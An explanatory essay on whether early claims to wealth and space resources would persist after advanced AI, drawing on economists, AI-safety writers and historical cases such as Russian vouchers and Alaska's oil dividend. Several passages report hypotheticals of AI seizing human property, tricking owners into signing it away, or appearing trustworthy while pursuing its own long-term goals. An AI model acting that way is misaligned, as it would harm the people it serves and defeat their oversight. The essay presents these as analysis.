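2. The forces that wore down earlier claims, such as wages, mistakes, death and conquest, become weaker or stop.
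3. Whoever holds resources early therefore keeps them, and the first division largely settles the last one.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the whole scenario makes little sense, but grants that its conclusion follows from its premises. Most of the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

### Who would still respect a deed to a galaxy?

The AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner used to tell friends in San Francisco that he wanted to buy galaxies, according to The Currency's *The connections that turned a precocious teen into the fallen Nostradamus*. He meant this literally, because he expected AI to unlock resources on a cosmic scale.

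In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen disputes the idea that AI shares will one day buy galaxies. In Lermen's view, property rests on force. A deed is an entry in a government database, and it is worth something only while somebody powerful defends it. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. An AI stronger than any government could likewise take what people own. Even if it obeyed the letter of the law, it could probably trick owners into signing everything away. Lermen adds that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

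The blogger Scott Alexander, replying in the comments, agrees that owners get nothing if AI has hostile goals. But AI companies currently try to make their systems follow a written specification, with instructions such as serving users well and obeying national law. If they succeed, the AI would follow existing property law along with its other instructions. The people in charge would mostly be rich and have little reason to change the law, and nobody would have much time to design a replacement. Alexander defends this only as one of many possible outcomes.

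Mowshowitz worries instead that AIs would end up as the owners. The best returns would go to whichever AIs were instructed to seek them, so if the law let AIs own property, they would gradually acquire nearly all of it. If the law didn't, AIs would find it hard to do business. *AI rights for human safety* proposes letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue, because otherwise humans and AIs would each do best by disabling the other. Mowshowitz suspects that AIs with such rights might eventually seize everyone else's property while respecting one another's.

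Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that property has not historically survived changes this large. The historical cases are mixed. English land titles survived the Industrial Revolution, and Kansas farmers kept theirs while the region moved into manufacturing. Titles were much less secure when a new power took control. The East India Company recognised the zamindars as owners because it wanted their taxes, but gave much less weight to the cultivators' customary rights. Georgia raffled off Cherokee farms while the Cherokee were still defending them in court.

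New rulers mostly kept the titles useful to them. This gives some support to Alexander if AI remains under existing governments, and to Lermen if AI becomes an independent power.

### Institutions that could outlive their founders

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the fullest case that the old forces of change will weaken, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Past rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values, and left behind institutions that drifted from what they had wanted. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, could remove all three limits.

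A government that wanted to fix its constitution permanently could train an AGI to enforce it and give that AGI control of police and military robots. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all, and would periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted from it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Two countries could bind each other by treaty in the same way, provided each could inspect the other's AI.

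Better forecasting would also help owners avoid bad investments, floods and rebellions. Once society had invented nearly everything it ever would, few new technologies could ruin them. If medicine or digital copies of their minds let them live indefinitely, they might not need heirs either.

Early control doesn't have to be perfectly secure at the start to last. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for only ten years but uses them to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure another 40. If each period carried a 10 percent chance of overthrow, the government would have a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which would total 10,230 years. If every period lasted only ten years, the same odds would cover just a century. The longer figure depends on whether the government can keep doubling the length of time it secures.

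Many historical attempts to make allocations permanent were made, and they generally failed. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 was meant to fix Bengal's land tax forever, but its landlord system ended after about 160 years. However, all these systems were run by officials and soldiers, who could die, change their minds or switch sides. We can't tell from these cases what would happen under an enforcer that does none of those things.

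The role of mistakes is easier to check against the historical record. Bleakley and Ferrie suspected that some of Georgia's lottery winners kept their gains because they were better at holding on to wealth. If so, good AI advice might reduce that difference in skill.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" starting within ten years at more than one in three.

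### If star systems are easy to defend

Conquest has ended many claims. Under defence dominance, holding territory is much easier than conquering it. This has happened before, with castles and later trenches, but MacAskill notes that attackers eventually found ways to overcome both.

He thinks early claims to star systems might last. An attacker would have to send weapons across several light years, while the defender could draw on the energy of an entire star, so a group that settled a star system might keep it indefinitely. Groups could still sell their systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would get most of the stars, and in an auction the richest would.

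How much this protects owners depends on the size of the advantage. If attackers had to spend five times as much as defenders, anyone with more than a sixth of all resources could hold out against everyone else combined. An owner with 1 percent would be safe from a neighbour with 4 percent but not from one with 20 percent, unless distance stopped the larger neighbour from concentrating its forces.

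Defence dominance also protects whoever occupies a territory, who may not be its legal owner. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how hard it would be to enforce ownership of a distant galaxy. If someone seized an occupied galaxy, the neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and respond, and they would have good reasons to stay out of it. An owner on Earth would depend on the machines sent there to recognise their legal claim. So the defence dominance that would make possession permanent could also make Aschenbrenner's kind of claim worthless.

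The Australian squatters had a similar advantage over their colonial government, though it was far closer to them than one star system is to another. They occupied the pasture first, and the law eventually accommodated them. The historical record supports the general idea that people in possession do well against a distant authority, but it doesn't show whether star systems will be hard to conquer.

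### When wages stop correcting inequality

Trammell and Patel focus on a more ordinary force, the pay that people without property can earn. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated more capital, the return on it fell and labor became more valuable, so wages rose.

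If a country has $100 billion of capital that earns 6 percent, the owners collect $6 billion a year. Suppose they save until they have $200 billion. If workers are still the bottleneck, the return might drop to 2.5 percent, and the owners would collect only $5 billion. If robots can do the work, the return might fall only to 5 percent, and the owners would collect $10 billion. Saving would reduce the owners' share of income in the first case and increase it in the second.

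If nearly all income came from capital, income inequality would move towards the level of wealth inequality. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. They expect the income figure to eventually exceed 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute little to an automated economy. Company shares should do better, and the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, while the poorest half own 1 percent. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

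Trammell and Patel rely on a second change to argue that the same families would remain the richest, because a high Gini coefficient alone does not imply this. At present, new companies create new fortunes, and a good share goes to founders who did not start out rich. If AIs become the entrepreneurs, somebody will own them and leave them to their heirs, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

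The Georgia lottery gives this some indirect support. Bleakley and Ferrie thought certain family characteristics mattered more than money, but those characteristics helped families in an economy that rewarded work and judgement. If they no longer earned anything, inherited money would matter more, and a windfall like the one in 1832 might last much longer. This is an inference, since nobody has observed an economy without wages.

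An AI transition might or might not weaken political reform. Trammell and Patel think a democracy would find redistribution easier, because it would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to make them work. But a ruling group with a robot army would not need popular support, and owners could move their capital faster. If one country raised its taxes, an investor with $100 million there and $100 million in another country could reinvest all her returns in the other. At a 5 percent return, doubling her capital there would take more than eight years. If capital doubled every year, it would take less than one.

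### Would labour really become worthless?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the economics. He points out that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour without limit.

Albrecht doubts the second because fast progress makes equipment obsolete. If a $100 machine loses 30 percent of its value in a year and savers want a 3 percent return, it has to earn $33 that year. For capital to grow without limit, every additional machine has to earn that much, no matter how many already exist. Otherwise accumulation eventually stops. Capital's share of income might reach 70 or 80 percent, and wages would make up the rest.

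Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent, which might meet Albrecht's condition for a while. But he makes a good case that "forever" is a demanding assumption, and that their essay skips a long period in which labour still matters. His objection is weaker against the argument about early claims. If capital's share of income rose from a third to 80 percent, wages would still offset inherited wealth, but much less than they do now.

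Ben Thompson objects from the demand side. He notes in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810. Two centuries later 1 percent did, and the rest had found jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects this to happen again because "humans want humans", and so will pay other people for art, company and podcasts even when a machine could supply something similar.

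The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discuss the same possibility in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). They use the term "relational sector" for goods and services that are worth more because a person was involved. If a fifth of all spending went to this sector, and it needed little equipment, wages would still be about a fifth of all income.

How much people would spend on human services is uncertain. Trammell and Patel reply that machines need not take every job, but only offer an alternative to each human service that most customers find close enough. Thompson's evidence that customers won't find these alternatives close enough is fairly thin. It includes the popularity of his own trade and the fall of Sora, an app for AI-made video, to 59th place in Apple's App Store. In the farming example, people moved from work that machines could do to work that machines could not, and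 the disagreement is over whether any work will remain that machines cannot do.

### If every owner could copy the best strategy

If property survives and wages no longer matter, owners' shares of wealth could still change, because some might invest better than others. Christiano starts from a simple model in which resources produce more resources, and whoever controls them controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, the shares never change. If some people spend, their shares shrink until the most patient owners hold nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing. He thinks the model has failed so far because the most important resource has been people, and no owner could control the next generation of them. Owners could control machines much more closely.

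In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considered competition in which some competitors are AIs with goals of their own. The assumption is that for any plan such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a matching plan and gain about as much. The name comes from a proof that the second player has no guaranteed way to win certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then use the same method, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible.

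The same reasoning applies to rival human owners. If each owner's AI can copy the best available plan, no owner gains relative to the others, and their shares stay roughly as they began. Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument, not a forecast.

Small differences in growth rates matter a great deal over time. If two equal fortunes grow at 10 percent and 7 percent a year, after 50 years the first has grown 117-fold and the second 29-fold. The faster-growing fortune has gone from half of the combined total to 80 percent, and after a century it has 94 percent. This gap can arise without either owner being foolish, for example if both earn 10 percent but one spends 3 percent of the fortune each year.

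Different attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Suppose people can repeatedly take a bet with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. In the long run, someone who always stakes a fifth of her money will see it grow by about 2 percent a round, while someone who always stakes half will see it shrink by about 3 percent. The first person is following the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved equally and had the same opportunities, people who invested in roughly this way would end up with almost all the wealth.

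An AI adviser could explain the Kelly rule to everyone but could not make everyone follow it. The AI researcher Wei Dai raised a version of this problem with Christiano. He argued that an AI that defers to its owner also defers to the owner's mistakes and short-term wishes, which puts it at a disadvantage to an AI pursuing its own long-term goals. The owner may also reject some plans because they are too subtle to understand. Christiano conceded part of this and worried that people might hand their resources to an AI that only seemed trustworthy.

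In the Georgia lottery, the winners ended up more unequal than the losers even though they had won lots of the same size. This counts against the assumption in cases where people make their own decisions. So even if the second step of the argument is right, the third needs rewording. Early owners as a group might keep everything while most families among them lose their place to the richest, most patient and best invested.

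### Fast growth could make today's assets trivial

The decline of the landowning aristocracy is a warning to anyone who expects to live off today's capital. Beren Millidge points out in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, yet became a minor force within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without a revolution. They had seemed perfectly placed to keep their position because factories and railways needed huge investments, which they could fund.

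Millidge gives several reasons. The valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and landowners were slow to switch. They also couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that started small and funded their own expansion. For similar reasons, no fund today can buy into every start-up. When investors don't understand a new business, they can't tell how much to charge for their money, so founders and managers keep more of the gain. AI could make this last problem much worse. Investors need reliable information to keep what they have, and *Keeping capital is the challenge* focuses mainly on this need.

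Commenters on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. This is compatible with Millidge's argument, since a family can grow richer while its share of total wealth collapses. Another commenter argued that AI would change the outcome if it reliably served its owners, as if aristocrats had commanded a share of the industrialists and workers equal to their share of the capital. This is the strategy-stealing assumption again, and it holds only to the extent that owners control their AI.

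The historical evidence is stronger for dilution than for any other part of this debate. Cheap imported grain cut the value of English estates, and low-orbit satellites have probably reduced the value of early geostationary positions. Faster growth would speed up dilution. If a group held 10 percent of the world's wealth in assets that merely kept their value, and everything else grew by 30 percent a year, its share would fall to about 0.06 percent in 20 years. Computer chips would lose value, and at the 30 percent annual depreciation that Albrecht considers plausible, a stock of them would be worth less than 3 percent of its original price after ten years. A claim on such assets lasts only if the owner keeps reinvesting in whatever replaces them.

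Growth of this kind dilutes old claims as long as people can keep making new capital. Eventually it would be limited by resources that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals and sunlight. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5 percent of world income today, and expect the share to stay low for a long time but approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The division of resources that lasts may therefore come much later than today's scramble for text, chips and grid connections. Today's owners would shape it only if they were still rich or powerful by then.

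That division could be quick once it began. MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. Georgia's farms suggest that claims could last longer if nearly everything is claimed quickly. The surveyors' grid there lasted so long partly because the state had assigned almost every lot at the start, which left few unclaimed lots for farmers who wanted to expand.

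## Rules proposed for dividing new resources

Very little law covers who could own a star. The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it, but it does not address whether a company may mine and sell lunar ice. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provided for an international system to share them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

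In 2015 the United States passed a law letting citizens own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Other countries don't have to accept the comparison, and the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) notes that no multilateral agreement settles whether private operators may own what they extract.

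The fishing comparison also works badly for stars. A company that surrounded a star with solar panels and used all its light would take most of the star's value without claiming ownership.

### The galaxy at today's prices

The essay *If the stars were given out today* calculates how many stars each person would get if they were first divided in proportion to present wealth. It uses a 2022 estimate of $450 trillion for the world's total wealth and assumes 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, so each person would get one star for every $4,500 of wealth.

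| Net worth | Share of population | Share of wealth | Milky Way stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 400 |

An equal division among 8 billion people would give each person about 12 stars. A division in proportion to wealth would give Elon Musk, who had $432 billion at the end of 2024, nearly 100 million stars.

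If people can also reach the roughly 20 billion galaxies that are not yet too far away, a dollar buys 4.4 million stars, and even the average person in the poorest group gets about 3 billion. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine anyone wanting more. A critic on the forum LessWrong disagrees, arguing that usable energy would eventually limit how long a person can live, so an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one.

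### Equal claims that people may sell

The most detailed recent proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind a widely read 2025 scenario about dangerous AI. It released a new scenario, *AI 2040*, on July 9, 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI research so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

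Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the group put its ideas about space in an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

As critics and commenters describe the central idea, everyone would receive a claim to about one ten-billionth of the resources that humanity can reach, or roughly two galaxies. They could later sell it, perhaps after a waiting period, though the supplement describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. A separate tenth of the resources would reward people who had behaved altruistically. The plan assumes that property survives superintelligence, which *On Owning Galaxies* doubts.

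The epilogue accepts that rich people would end up with many of the galaxies because they could buy other people's claims. The LessWrong critic thinks this repeats the mistake Russia made when it privatised its industry.

### What happened to Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. About 144 million people did. They could exchange the voucher for shares at an auction or at their own workplace, put it into an investment fund, or sell it for cash. For most of the programme a voucher sold for roughly $5 to $20, though Anatoly Chubais, the official in charge, had said it would one day be worth as much as two cars.

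Many people had good reasons to sell their vouchers. Prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, so families needed cash, and hardly anyone could tell which factories had a future. Shares rarely paid dividends, and managers could ignore small shareholders. About 600 investment funds collected some 45 million vouchers, but many of the funds later failed or disappeared. Some businessmen bought vouchers in bulk, including Kakha Bendukidze, who used them to build a large stake in Uralmash, one of the country's biggest machinery makers.

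But most of the shares never went to ordinary voucher holders. In about three quarters of firms, the workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the shares at a price based on old accounts, and inflation had made that price almost trivial. The state kept some of the rest, so an outsider with a voucher was usually bidding for a minority stake. By 1994 insiders owned around two thirds of the average privatised firm, and managers then bought shares from their workers, who were sometimes pressured to sell.

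The most notorious deals came after the vouchers expired. In late 1995 the government, short of money before an election, borrowed from banks and put up its stakes in a dozen large companies as security. The banks helped run the auctions that decided who would make the loans. The bank Menatep organised the auction for 45 percent of the oil company Yukos, and a company linked to Menatep won it for $159 million. The government did not repay the loans, and the lenders ended up with the shares.

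The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that people blame these "loans for shares" deals for too much. The stakes were a small part of the Russian stock market, and most of the rise in inequality had happened before 1995. By about 2003, 22 business groups controlled roughly 40 percent of the industry that the economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky studied. They had built their holdings through vouchers, cheap insider shares, the 1995 deals and later takeovers, and nobody has measured precisely how much each contributed.

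So Russia is weaker evidence against tradable claims than it first appears. The vouchers covered only part of the economy, and much of the concentration would have happened even if people couldn't have sold them. But the voucher prices show how little people will accept for a claim when they need cash and can't judge its value.

### Could the rich afford to buy everyone's galaxies?

A commenter on Plan A raises a good objection to the Russian comparison. If everyone on Earth received a share of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money in the world to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

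How many claims millionaires could buy depends on the price holders would accept. Millionaires own about $214 trillion, according to the wealth figures above. Suppose they spend a tenth of that on claims, and there are 8 billion claims. They could buy fewer than 3 percent of the claims at $100,000 each, but all of them at $2,500 each.

Plan A's other policies should push the price up. The scenario includes a yearly payment to every American, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. People with that income would not need to sell a galaxy to cover their living expenses. But potential buyers would also be richer, and they could keep making offers for centuries. If 1 percent of the remaining holders sold each year, 63 percent would have sold within a century. A waiting period would give people time to learn what their claims were worth, but sales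 at that rate would still add up to 63 percent in the century after it ended.

Tradable claims could do harm before anyone received one, because people who expect present wealth to buy galaxies later have more reason to get rich before superintelligence arrives and to oppose safety rules that would slow them down. According to the LessWrong critic, the supplement recognises a similar danger, that people who expect bargaining power to decide who gets what will spend the crucial years competing for it. Such competition would be rent dissipation on an enormous scale.

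### Releasing the resource in stages

The supplement also considers distributing 10 percent of the resources at first, another 10 percent after a century and another after a millennium. People who did badly in the first round would have another chance, and governments could correct mistakes between rounds.

The closest precedent is the gradual sale of federal land in Alabama and Florida, which left farmers more room to expand than Georgia's lotteries did.

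The LessWrong critic would release space by distance. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years. This would leave most of the resources for later, because the first sphere holds only roughly a hundredth of the stars within 10,000 light-years. The share would be a thousandth if stars were evenly spread, but the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc.

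The owners of the first sphere would live closest to the next shell and might ignore its boundary, as Australia's squatters ignored the limits set for them. Someone would have to keep defending the reserve, as with the national satellite reservations.

Staged release also requires deciding who counts as a person in later rounds. If each round divides resources equally per head, someone who makes 999 digital copies of themselves before the next round could collect 1,000 shares. A government could count all the copies as one holder, as the LessWrong critic suggests, but it would still have to decide how to treat children raised, or designed, to obey their parents.

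### Claims that nobody may sell

The LessWrong critic's first choice is an inalienable right, one that its holder cannot sell, pledge or give away. The law already treats some property this way. Americans can't sell their future Social Security payments, and most countries ban the sale of organs. The critic expects owners would still find a use for their share, such as hiring machines to mine it and send the output home.

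The ban would have to cover long leases too. At 5 percent interest, a 99-year lease paid in advance is worth about 99 percent as much as the property itself, so anyone allowed to grant one could in effect sell. Even a 20-year lease is worth 62 percent. A ban strict enough to stop this would also stop many deals that leave both sides better off.

Banning sales doesn't necessarily keep control widely spread. In Czechoslovakia's 1992 voucher scheme, citizens could not legally sell their vouchers. They put more than 70 percent of their voucher points into investment funds, and a few fund managers gained control of much of the country's industry.

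**Alaska's oil dividend** is probably the best example of a claim that has stayed equal. Under a 1976 constitutional amendment, at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into an investment fund, and the state has paid residents a dividend from the fund's earnings every year since 1982. Children receive the same amount as adults. Residents have to qualify again each year by living in Alaska, so nobody can sell a lifetime of dividends.

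Alaska originally planned to favour early arrivals by paying residents $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050, and a recent arrival $50. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 as unequal treatment, and the state paid everyone $1,000.

In more than 40 years, Alaskans' shares have stayed equal and nobody has been able to accumulate other people's dividends, but the size of the payment is much less secure. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could decide the amount annually. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, but was worth less than a third as much after inflation.

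**Alaska Native corporations** were created in 1971, when Congress extinguished Native claims to land across Alaska. In exchange, it gave $962.5 million and about 44 million acres to these new corporations, which Native people owned. Each eligible person alive on December 18, 1971 generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation.

Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and the ancestral land with them. In 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, and the regional corporations have kept it. This is a clear success for banning sales, because without the ban a poor family in 1992 could easily have sold its shares for very little.

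The ban could not stop the corporations from losing money. The economist Steve Colt found that the 12 regional corporations lost about $380 million in their business operations between 1974 and 1993, or roughly 80 percent of the cash they started with. They offset some of these losses with income from natural resources and from selling their tax losses to profitable companies.

The cut-off date also excluded children born after it, who had to wait for a gift or an inheritance to receive shares. If a shareholder left 100 shares to four children, each got 25. Some corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger people, which reduces existing shareholders' fraction of the company.

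Giving everyone alive in 2040 a share of space would have the same flaw, because it would treat one generation equally but make every later one depend on what that generation chose to pass on. The Alaska dividend avoids this because it goes to current residents.

### Waiting before anyone settles

Governments could also put off the division until they knew more. The essay *carving up the future* warns against moving too fast. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line dividing the lands outside Christian Europe between them. They had no maps of the Americas, and Columbus still thought he had reached Asia. The essay suggests that people start by agreeing on what no settlement may include, such as an immortal dictator or minds designed to hide their suffering.

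Other European powers never accepted the line, and England, France and the Netherlands founded colonies on both sides of it. Portuguese settlers in Brazil also pushed far beyond it, and Spain recognised most of their gains in 1750. The agreement is part of why Brazilians speak Portuguese, but it did not settle which country would own which land.

A deal between the United States and China could have a similar weakness if other countries had no part in it. A deal that held could also do harm. Some critics of Plan A worry that if China received a permanent share of space, one autocrat could control an enormous number of future lives, and the treaty would protect that control.

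Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours delaying decisions about space and making early arrangements explicitly temporary. It warns that a single country or company could otherwise turn a brief technological lead into a lasting one by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early to design the law on such claims, which is compatible with waiting to apply it.

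If the resources to be divided are the whole reachable universe, waiting to divide them would lose almost none of them. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that cosmic expansion puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach each year. That is about four galaxies out of 20 billion, so a century of debate would lose about 400.

Antarctica is the most encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of it by the 1950s, and some of the claims overlapped. A 1959 treaty froze all the claims without deciding which were valid, and a later agreement banned mining. The freeze has lasted more than 60 years, though it has not been tested by a period when mining Antarctica was obviously profitable. Temporary permits on good land have a worse record, since Australia's squatters soon turned their annual licences into long leases.

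A delay would also have to bind everyone. If one group launched early, others might be unable to catch its spacecraft, and under defence dominance they could not easily remove the group afterwards. Forethought therefore discusses an idea from the Plan A supplement of putting a "nightwatchman" AI on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. The nightwatchman would be more powerful than anything else in the new colony. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's star systems and from launching any craft without its own nightwatchman.

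It could also enforce rules against racing. Without them, settlers might burn much of a star's energy to make their probes slightly faster than their rivals', like homesteaders farming at a loss to claim land first. Forethought says nobody knows how large this waste would be.

Past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, but the nearest star is more than four light-years away, so the case for local enforcement is strong. But mistakes in the rules of a system that nobody can overpower would be very hard to undo. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could affect every colony. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

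### Shares in the companies that build AI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop advanced AI under government oversight and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. If AI produced vast wealth, the profits would go to owners in many countries. The plan would need no new world authority, and foreign governments would have less reason to fear the project if they owned part of it.

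When a company opens to all investors, each person's stake depends on how much they can invest. If the company's value then rises 100-fold, a person who could spare $100 ends up with $10,000, a person who could spare $1 million ends up with $100 million, and someone with no savings gets nothing. Later buyers may gain little, because a share price, like the price of a taxi licence, already reflects what buyers expect to earn.

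The number of shareholders can grow even as ownership becomes more concentrated, as happened during British privatisation in the 1980s. The government advertised shares in its telephone and gas companies to the public at attractive prices, and the number of individual shareholders rose from about 3 million to roughly 11 million. The proportion of the British stock market held by individuals fell from 28 percent in 1981 to about 20 percent in 1990, as pension funds and other institutions bought more. Many of the new shareholders owned very little, and many sold quickly for a profit.

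Governments could get around the problem of savings by buying shares for their citizens or requiring companies to issue some for free. Another model is the satellite organisation Intelsat, where each member country's share depended on how much it used the network. The American share fell from 61 percent in 1964 to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries' use grew. Few founding allocations have contained a rule for shrinking the first claimant's share. A similar rule for AI would have to work without the agreement of a company or country that decided it no longer needed partners.

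### Leases and auctions with a public dividend

A government can also keep the resource, charge people to use it and pay the money out to everyone. Plan A does this with computing power. According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries limit how much of it they build each year, companies trade permits within the limit, and the proceeds fund the citizens' dividend.

It also limits robots. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) quotes a cap of 80 million American robots in 2032, with a permit for each costing about $200,000. The number may grow fourfold a year, so about 60 million of those permits would be new. If the government sold them all at that price, it would collect $12 trillion, or about $34,000 for each American. If it grandfathered them to companies that already made robots, those companies would receive the $12 trillion instead. A single clause in a law could settle this choice,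 which could create the largest founding allocation in history.

Dividing the cap between countries is harder, and Bayesian Investor sees no obvious compromise. Equal limits per person would reduce China's current lead in robots. Limits based on how many robots each country already had would preserve that lead, and the United States would object. This is the usual dispute over grandfathering, but no legislature has authority over both countries to settle it.

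Spectrum auctions show that governments can sell new rights for very large sums, but an outright auction of galaxies would be a poor deal for the public. Bidders can't pay more than they have or can borrow, so even if they offered all $450 trillion of the world's wealth, the price would average $22,500 a galaxy. Each person's share would be about $56,000, for a resource that might support trillions of lives. A later generation might well call the sale a fraud and cancel it, as Georgia did with its 1795 land sale.

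A lease with a royalty suits a resource of unknown value better, because the public's income rises with the output. American oil leases already work this way. But someone has to measure the output, which would be hard from several light-years away without something like the nightwatchman to keep the accounts.

A public dividend also doesn't settle who counts as the public. Alaska pays its oil dividend to its own residents, although other Americans bought and defended the land. Plan A promises other countries a share of AI's future wealth in return for following the rules, but Astral Codex Ten says these countries don't really have a vote and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture". The two governments that controlled the chips could stop paying at any time.
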